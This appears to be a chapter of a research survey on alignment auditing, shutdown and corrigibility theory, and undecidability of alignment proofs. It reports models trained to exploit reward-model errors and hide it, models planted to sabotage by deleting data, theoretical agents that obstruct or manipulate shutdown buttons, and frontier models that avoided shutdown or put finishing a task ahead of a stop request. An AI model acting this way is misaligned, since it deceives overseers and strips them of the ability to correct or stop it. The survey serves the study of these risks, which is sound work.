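The most direct way to test whether auditors can detect a particular danger is to deliberately train a model to have it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue high scores from reward models, even where it predicted that users would be worse off. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. Then they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It went on to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just 47 separate behaviors. They also trained it not to disclose any of this.

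Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and one of those agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send the model messages.

| Team | Access | Result | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 31 |
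| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The fastest solution took one person 90 minutes. That auditor fed the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature was about errors in reward models, and the texts that activated it included some of the invented documents, which made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million training texts the teams received.

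Marks and colleagues found afterwards that an ordinary search for texts with a similar meaning would have turned up the same documents, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks. The third team never looked inside the model, although it had the weights. It got the model to continue sentences that began like private notes, noticed mentions of reward models, and planned to search the training data for those words. It found the documents slightly sooner, through an invented name that happened to occur in them. The common factor among the successful teams was access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did beat the search in other cases, but this experiment can't show that auditors needed them.

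It was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data included documents stating the key to the objective. If a model picked up a bad objective from millions of ordinary examples, there would be no such document. But it may also have been harder, since Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to conceal the objective. The four teams differed in size and skill, so the hours in the table are a poor guide to which technique is best.

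Later work has tried to fix some of these weaknesses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation, so that researchers can compare auditing techniques on more than one case. Also in 2026, Anthropic set up a blind audit of three models that it had trained to sabotage the company when its own staff used them, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models generally behaved well elsewhere. Anthropic didn't train them to hide the sabotage or to evade auditors. Any useful audit would therefore have to catch them, but an audit that did might still miss a saboteur that was trying to stay hidden.

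Anthropic's audits of real models raise the same question that Nanda raised about deception. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the audit of Claude Opus 4 took a great deal of researchers' time, and that afterwards nobody could be sure it had caught everything. AI agents that carry out audits may reduce the time researchers need to spend. The best available way to check whether audits miss things is to test them on models with planted objectives, because those are the only cases where somebody knows the right answer.

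### Full understanding and particular dangers

The six questions from the comparison with *Perceptrons* and Lighthill give different answers for these two aims.

| Question | "Nobody can fully understand a network" | "Looking inside can't find particular dangers" |
|---|---|---|
| What did anyone prove? | Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard | Nothing that bears on it directly |
| Which class? | Multilayer perceptrons; the counts of rival explanations come from tiny trained ones | No defined class; the evidence comes from today's tools and models |
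| Worst or typical case, exact or approximate? | Worst case for the theorem, typical case for the tiny networks | Nanda means near-certainty against a system that may be hiding something |
| Does the approach belong to the class? | Only if researchers insist on the smallest circuit or a unique explanation | Only if they rely on interpretability alone |
| Nearest escape, and the evidence against it? | Long explanations that machines write and search; a decade of disappointing methods | Several imperfect checks together, or AI researchers; errors in current tools |
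| What would refute it? | People rebuild a capable model from their explanation of it | Auditors regularly catch hidden objectives that leave no trace in the training data |

Pessimism about full understanding is better supported than optimism, and nearly all of that support comes from past attempts. The theorem adds little, because a person could understand a network through a circuit that isn't the smallest. A reader who replied to Nanda proposed the test in the last row. If people knew how a model produces its intelligence, they could build another one from the parts they had explained. Nobody is close to doing that with a language model.

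The sweeping version of the claim is already false for particular dangers, since auditors have used a model's internal features to help find a hidden objective. Nanda doubts only that such methods will ever be reliable enough to depend on by themselves, and a few successes can't refute that. Refuting it would take many blind audits, including some of harmless models to show how often auditors raise false alarms. Even then, the audits would only measure how well people find the kinds of danger that somebody had thought to plant.

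## Does competent pursuit of goals work against accepting correction?

Audits will miss some dangers, so developers also want to be able to stop and repair a system after deploying it. This is trivial with most software. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know it can be switched off and has no way to prevent it. But an agent that understands its situation and can use the internet could copy itself to another server or talk its overseers out of stopping it.

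### Coffee and arithmetic

Yudkowsky expects such an agent to resist correction for a version of the reason the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave when he said "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, such as proving theorems or making paperclips. An agent will also achieve more of its current goal if nobody changes that goal, because an agent whose goal was no longer to make paperclips would make fewer of them. The agent doesn't have to fear death to resist, as long as it is good at working out what its goal requires.

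If so, training for competence works against corrigibility. In the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky compares the problem to arithmetic. Suppose a system has learned the general rules of addition from doing many sums, and someone then tries to teach it that 222 + 222 = 555. It may give that answer on problems like those in its training, but on unfamiliar ones it will probably go back to 444, because that fits everything else it has learned. Yudkowsky thinks accepting shutdown is a similar exception for a system that is generally good at getting around obstacles. He adds that the reasoning that leads a system to resist shutdown may appear only at high levels of intelligence. He has even less hope for the alternative, an AI that wants exactly what people want and therefore never needs correcting.

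The answer 555 is wrong because it contradicts the rest of arithmetic, but stopping on request is consistent with an agent's goal if the goal includes it. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can state such a goal precisely and whether training can instil it.

### One agent, two utility functions

Yudkowsky and three colleagues had tried to state one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and assumed that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected number. The programmers write a normal utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function $U_S$, which rewards the agent for shutting down. The simplest combination is

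$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the shutdown button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

The agent should shut down when its button is pressed, and should neither prevent a press nor cause one. Any machines or programs it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should maximise $U_N$.

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can either obstruct the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or deliberately alarm people, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on the value $U_S$ assigns to shutting down.

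| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it | Alarm people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **89.1** | 9.9 |
| 100 | **100** | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | **189.9** |

If the agent's reward for being switched off is too low, it obstructs the shutdown button. If the reward is too high, the agent tries to get itself switched off, and might do real harm to persuade people to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise whenever the agent can take manipulative actions of this kind.

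A reward of 100 removes the agent's incentive to obstruct the button, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it finds a method that makes its work worth 110, leaving the button alone is worth 105 but obstructing it is worth 108.1.

Programmers could also penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster design that burns the bread. They reject it because it would give the agent a reason to look for ways to influence people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

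### Indifference to the button

A better repair is to let the payment adjust itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI under the watch of someone with a finger on a detonator. The AI would have good reason to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea by adding a correction to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's first action $a$:

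$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here $E$ is the value the agent expects. The correction makes shutting down worth as much to the agent as carrying on, so if the expected value of carrying on rises from 100 to 110, the correction rises too. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it won't give up even a little of its normal work to change the chance of a press.

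However, the correction also compensates the agent for damage it ought to avoid. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop safely after a press would take 1 unit of work, and leaving this out would make a shutdown 1,000 units worse according to $U_S$. The correction makes up for all 1,000 units, so the agent leaves out the safe stop. It would do the same to save any amount of work, no matter how much damage resulted.

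The correction also gives the agent a reason to have itself shut down when it is unlucky. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of carrying on, given no press, is 10. The correction makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm and gets 10 however the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button.

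Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The building site problem is harder to fix, because they wanted the agent to behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser of $U_N$ until somebody presses the button, and such a maximiser wouldn't use any resources to keep the button working. They also had no definition of a safe shutdown, which for an agent in charge of a crane perhaps shouldn't mean dropping everything at once.

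Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open". Their failure to find a formula is evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof, and their theorems cover only particular ways of combining two utility functions. Bernard Widrow's failure to train networks with several layers was similar evidence, and others later succeeded with a different kind of unit. Soares and colleagues wrote that the right framework for corrigibility would quite likely "look nothing like" theirs and might not involve maximising utility at all.

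### What Thornley proved

Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, whatever goes on inside it. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or treats them as exactly equal in value. They are transitive if, whenever it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

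| Subject of the theorem | Conditions on the agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a preference about the button | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available; its preferences are transitive; it thinks at least one step ahead; it prefers better chances of a better outcome; shifting probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it; it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such | If it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, it tries to prevent a press; if it prefers what follows a press, it tries to cause one |
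| Having such a preference | Independence from other options, transitivity, completeness | If it has no preference between two options, improving either one, however slightly, creates a preference |
| Paying to act on it | The same three conditions; histories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown are equally good; some patience | It will sometimes give up utility now to prevent or cause a press later, and a more patient agent will give up more |

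The theorem about acting assumes that the agent gives up nothing by tampering, and that tampering changes only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. The result then follows almost immediately, since an agent that would rather carry on will tamper if that makes carrying on more likely.

The theorem about having a preference explains why few useful agents will be neutral. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short run can then be exactly as good to the agent as at most one long run, so it can be neutral about at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other.

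Patience makes an agent willing to give up more to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and an extra day without discoveries is worth nothing to it. It will then also prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today followed by a shutdown tonight. So it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown if that lets it discover 101 tomorrow.

Any agent that is sure to leave its button alone must break at least one of the conditions, and Thornley looked for one that a useful agent could safely break. An agent that doesn't think one step ahead would be useless. The obvious candidate is the condition about tampering, because developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of the result. If they punish an agent for blocking the button, it may learn only not to block it, and might still make threats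 or build a decoy button. Or its dislike of tampering may be strong enough in training but too weak when it has an unusually good opportunity to tamper. These are reasonable worries about how training generalises, but they are not part of any theorem.

### Requests, dogs and albino snakes

In Thornley's model, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this makes a large difference. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it on command. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down learns that people expect harm if it continues. If it cares about their wishes, it may also dislike ignoring a request, and so violate the condition about tampering without any special training.

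The coffee argument has a similar gap. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without being its best choice overall, if its other goals include respecting what people want.

Thorstad's replies work only for an agent that cares about people to some extent. A paperclip maximiser that receives an urgent request to shut down learns that people are alarmed, but gets no reason to think that shutting down would lead to more paperclips. Thorstad accepts this, but says that anyone who expects such indifference has to argue for it separately, because an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right, because the theorems establish what agents with certain preferences will do, while the pessimistic conclusion also depends on which preferences training produces.

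Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to supply one. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go to one of $n$ other states that it could keep returning to. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those states gives a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the future. So $n$ out of every $n+1$ goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

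This share of goals is also the probability of resistance if training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. Thorstad objects that, under this assumption, training would have no influence on behaviour in new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino snake if it had never seen one. Today's models generalise much better than that, though imperfectly. The mathematics is correct, but, as with von Neumann's proof about hidden variables, the conclusion depends on an assumption that the systems in question needn't satisfy.

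### Must a competent agent have complete preferences?

The most promising condition to drop may be completeness, which two of Thornley's three theorems need. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that people often have incomplete preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. We can't explain these choices by giving each flavour a number for how much the person likes it, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, and mint with chocolate chips would need a higher number than plain mint.

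Coherence arguments are meant to show that a competent agent can't keep incomplete preferences. Suppose the customer starts with mint chocolate chip, and someone offers to swap it for pistachio and then to swap the pistachio for plain mint. If the customer tosses a coin to decide on each swap, they have a one in four chance of ending up with plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump when the victim ends up paying for something that was available for free. A capable agent might notice the danger and complete its preferences to avoid it, and Thornley's theorems would then apply.

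But the agent could also adopt a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The customer who gave up mint chocolate chip would then refuse plain mint, and could still choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Philosophers call making a plan and sticking to it resolute choice. Some, including Johan Gustafsson, consider it irrational to let the past affect a choice between the same two options. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to someone building an agent, who only needs resolute choice to be possible.

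If the rule works, coherence arguments don't show that every competent agent must have complete preferences. Training for competence might still tend to make preferences complete, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### An agent that is neutral about time

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Given two day-long runs, such an agent might always prefer the one with more paperclips, but no number of paperclips would make it reliably choose a day-long run over an hour-long one. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

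With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent will make 10 paperclips in a short run and 50 in a long one, and each is equally likely. By giving up one paperclip in either case, it can raise the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary maximiser compares

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30 \quad \text{with} \quad 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 49 = 45$$

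and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent leaves out the probabilities. It compares $10 + 50 = 60$ with $9 + 49 = 58$ and leaves the button alone. This works even though the agent cares only about paperclips, so developers wouldn't have to get its other goals right first.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. An agent plays many rounds on the same grid without remembering earlier ones, and gets less reward for a round length it has already chosen often. In the second round, with the experiment's settings, repeating the first length multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember which length it chose, the best it can do is choose one at random and then collect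 as many coins as that length allows.

In new grids, the agents collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose, 11% to 18% more than agents with an ordinary reward. Their choice of length was about as random as a 79–21 split. A language model that answered written versions of the puzzle always chose the best option for its length, and its choice of length was about as random as a 62–38 split. These results are encouraging for an unusual training method, but the largest grids were five squares by five, and no agent in them could seriously resist its overseers.

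The main objection is that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In one of the grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the delay button and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses half the time and averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still press only half the time and average 501. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it scores an agent relative to the length it chooses. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax" and thinks developers should know how serious the danger is before they accept it. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense. He regards POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align an agent fully or to make it dislike resisting.

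*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes agents whose final goal is to be shut down, and which do useful work as a means to it. If such an agent escaped control, it would switch itself off. The standard objection (see the table above) is that the agent might threaten people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

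### Ranking the goals, or having only one

Nayebi, who proved the lower bounds on agreeing about many values, keeps complete preferences but doesn't add everything into a single running total. In a design presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, an agent has five separate utilities, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. The ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same, so an agent can't make up for disabling its off switch by doing its task extremely well. Nayebi proves that an agent with these utilities is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game described below, including over many steps, and that small errors in learning or planning raise the chance of failure only in proportion to their size.

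The proof assumes an agent that already has the five utilities, at least approximately. As Nayebi says, it is an open question whether developers can train a language model to have them. A strict ranking also carries a danger that Soares and colleagues foresaw in 2015. An agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

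Max Harms (2024) suggested making corrigibility an agent's only goal. An agent that wants only to help particular people oversee and correct it has no other goal to protect from correction. This answers the arithmetic comparison, since deference is no longer an exception to some other aim. Harms also hoped that a mostly corrigible agent would become more corrigible over time, because it would help people find its remaining faults.

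The difficulty is training the agent to have the goal. Thornley points out that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating a user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user, and that the difference depends on what people want. Training could easily instil a slightly different goal, such as making overseers feel in control. An agent with that goal would have no reason to help anyone correct the mistake.

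### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept correction because it doesn't know exactly what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this in a model called the off-switch game. A robot wants whatever a certain person wants, and is considering an act worth +10 to that person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

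Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the act is good, deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because the person will prevent the bad cases. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e$$

This is above zero as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time. The robot leaves its off switch alone because it can learn something useful from the person's decision.

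The incentive to defer disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the act is worth +10, acting gives it 10 and deferring gives it $10(1-e)$, so deferring is worse unless the person never errs, in which case the two are equal. Near-certainty can be enough. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone once it is more than about 95% sure that the act is good.

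That does no harm if the robot is right, but Soares and colleagues had already described how it could be confidently wrong. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and to find out what satisfies them, trusting that they can complain if something goes wrong. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist when people try to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it doesn't treat their protests as evidence against the goal.

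In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the model to repeated decisions, in which an AI system chooses whether to act or ask while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. They prove that any extra independence that benefits the AI can't harm the person if the two sides' incentives fit together in a particular way and asking is a burden for the AI. They treat these conditions as specifications for designers to meet, not as facts about AI systems. Their training reduced safety violations in tasks where language models used software tools. But in their game, a person can't override the AI if it chooses not to ask, so safety depends on designers giving it the right incentives.

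*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a similar game. Its title combines three remedies that other researchers have mostly pursued separately. Non-Archimedean utilities are ranked, like Nayebi's, so that no amount of a lower good makes up for the loss of a higher one.

### How today's models respond

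Frontier models sometimes resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a study of thirteen models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. When they were told to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that clearer explanations eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

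*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on more varied work and gave them a way to confirm that a request was genuine. Overall, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the kind of work. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weights model, had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always complied.

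Most of the models complied less often when they couldn't confirm who was asking. On one set of tasks, Qwen failed to comply in 47.5% of cases and Fable 5 in 23%. Some of this caution is desirable, since an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones, while Qwen obeyed none.

The behaviour of the models in Schlatter's study changed enormously with the wording of their instructions, which suggests that they were mostly weighing one instruction against another. If an ideal agent with a fixed goal understood that people wanted to shut it down and had decided to resist, a clearer instruction wouldn't change its mind. This difference is a good reason not to read the results as evidence of a settled drive to survive, or to apply theorems about consistent preferences to these models without checking that they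 have such preferences.

Yet some of the refusals do fit the coffee argument. Biyani and colleagues report that the model said its task came first in 12% to 26% of cases of non-compliance, depending on the kind of work. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request to stop was genuine but put off stopping because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but a strong tendency to finish the job, which training for competence encourages, would be enough to explain such refusals without any wish to survive.

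More competent models don't necessarily resist correction more. In Biyani's tests with confirmation, a small model resisted most and some of the strongest resisted least, while in Schlatter's study the three most capable models resisted most until someone told them not to. Neither comparison isolates competence, because developers also differ in how they train their models to follow instructions. A better test would compare increasingly capable models with the same safety training to see whether resistance becomes more common. If it did, that would support Yudkowsky's claim. If it didn't, he could still say that the real problem begins with more intelligent systems, but he would need a reason independent of the trend to expect that change.

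## Do undecidability results rule out proof that an AI is aligned?

Developers would worry less about whether a model will accept shutdown if they could prove, before anyone used it, that it would behave well. Several papers argue that no such proof is possible. Most rely on a theorem about computer programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. "It never prints the word *fire*" is such a property, but "its code is under a thousand lines long" isn't. The property must also be non-trivial, meaning some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

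The proof shows that a perfect checker for the property would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Consider a program that runs forever whatever its input, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.) Some other program, $G$, has the property. To find out whether a program $M$ halts on an input $i$, write a new program $N$ that does two things in order:

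1. Run $M$ on $i$ and ignore the result.
2. Do whatever $G$ would do with the input that $N$ received.

If $M$ halts, $N$ computes what $G$ computes, so $N$ has the property. If $M$ never halts, $N$ never finishes its first step, so it lacks the property. We could therefore find out whether $M$ halts by running the checker on $N$. No algorithm can do that for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

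### From arbitrary programs to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to harm. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, and then harms people. The program causes harm if and only if the Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether harm will follow. The paper defines containment as blocking every harmful run and allowing all the others, and concludes that this is also impossible.

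The theorem doesn't exclude controls that block everything harmful and some harmless things as well. Such controls could be useful, unlike one that prevents all harm by blocking everything. The abstract of the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called "such containment" impossible. By 2021 this had become "total containment", and the researchers had added that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The title still says that superintelligence can't be contained, but most engineers would gladly accept an arbitrarily small error rate.

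Alfonseca and colleagues extend their result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It also compared Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, which doesn't stop anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem.

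The proof gives another reason to doubt the assumption. In it, the Turing machine's run counts as harmless whatever the machine computes, because the machine has no contact with the world. So the ability to run any program isn't dangerous by itself. An AI could run any calculation and still be provably unable to open a safe, if none of its instructions can affect the lock. Such a proof is much harder for an AI that talks to people, because the AI might persuade someone to open the safe. The difficulty there is that nobody has a precise definition of harmless conversation, which is a separate problem from the one Rice's theorem describes.

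Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of *Impossibility Results in AI*, goes further. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his advice that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls unverifiability "a fundamental limitation" on checking mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents alike. It argues, quoting Luke Muehlhauser, that we can never be completely certain that our formal reasoning contains no errors. This is true, but it applies equally to Pythagoras' theorem. It is a good reason to double-check a proof of alignment, but it gives us no reason to think such a proof is impossible.

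Yampolskiy also quotes the argument that if a system can do something truly unexpected, nobody can verify that it is safe. That doesn't follow either, because a chess program can surprise its programmers with every move even if they have proved that it will never make an illegal one.

### Deciding programs one at a time

Undecidability concerns infinitely many programs at once. For any finite list of programs, a table of correct answers exists, although it may be very hard to find. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate both points with the busy beaver. Among Turing machines with the same number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts. In 2021 nobody knew which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted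 that people would never prove the answer.

In 2024 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved that the fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof covers 181,385,789 machines and that the proof checker Coq verified all of it. Programs settled all but 13 of the machines, and each of those 13 needed its own proof. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps. Any five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and runs for more than 47,176,870 steps will never halt, so anyone can decide the halting problem for these machines by running them and counting the steps.

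These are tiny programs, and the difficulty grows quickly. Some six-state machines appear to pose hard, unsolved mathematical problems, although nobody designed them to. CSER's remark that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort is therefore a little too optimistic, especially for neural networks, which people train rather than write line by line. One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove from the axioms that it does. So a proof about one particular program can be impossible too, at least from a given set of axioms.

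The group made progress partly because its programs didn't have to settle every case. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". An alignment checker could likewise certify only the programs it can prove are aligned. By Rice's theorem, any checker that always finishes and never certifies a misaligned program must fail to certify some aligned ones. But developers choose which program to release, so they need only one that passes. If the checker answers "unknown", they can rewrite the program and try again. Nobody knows whether a program as capable as today's best models could pass.

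### Machines that halt by design

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building systems from parts and operations already proved safe, so that the proof is built along with the system.

An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input has $L$ bits, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a judge could in principle examine the output for each. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, but checking every output is impractical. An input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, already allows about $10^{90}$ possibilities.

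It is much easier to put the judge inside the system. The judge checks each of the network's outputs, and if one fails, the system returns a harmless default answer. The system's answers then always pass the check, whatever the network does. As Melo and colleagues say, this moves the difficulty to the judge, because someone has to write a program that recognises a bad answer.

An agent that keeps acting in a loop might never stop, even if each run of the model inside it ends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues, therefore suggests a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues state that halting makes it decidable whether an agent is aligned, but doesn't make the agent aligned.

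Halting may not be necessary. Engineers have verified operating systems, which are supposed to run indefinitely. A judge could also approve each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it, so that each step has to finish but the whole run doesn't. The judge might still miss harm that builds up over many innocent-looking actions, but limiting the total number of steps wouldn't necessarily prevent that either.

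### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes a more careful case against proof. Agarwal notes that the language models people use have limited context and finite numerical precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. For these models, the paper relies on a claim about how long verification takes. It says that no verifier can have all three of these properties:

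- sound: it never certifies a misaligned system
- complete: it never rejects an aligned one
- fast: its running time grows at most like some fixed power of the system's size

Part of the argument rests on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A small example shows why it is hard. A ReLU outputs $\max(0, z)$. For three on-off inputs, the expression

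$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 if at least one input is on and 0 if all three are off. A network can add up many such expressions, one for each condition in a logic puzzle. (If a condition needs an input to be off, $1-a$ replaces $a$.) With 500 conditions, the output reaches 500 only if the inputs solve the whole puzzle. To verify that the output always stays below 500, one must show that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for every puzzle. Extra units can deal with inputs that are neither on nor off.

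If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, this establishes the trilemma for some properties. Agarwal's claim that it holds for any non-trivial alignment property goes too far. For example, whether a network gives a given answer to a particular question is a non-trivial property, and running the network once settles it. The hardness is also worst-case, and Agarwal accepts that exact verifiers can be practical for components of moderate size.

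Agarwal then offers a separate theorem meant to hold even if someone finds a fast method for every NP problem. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned one might agree on all of them, so a sound verifier would have to reject both, which would make it incomplete.

The paper's own example shows what is wrong with this. A system is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input $x$ exceeds $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. Agarwal compares a system with $\theta = 0.04$ to one with $\theta = 0.06$. Their outputs differ only for inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier can't tell them apart unless it tests an input in that range.

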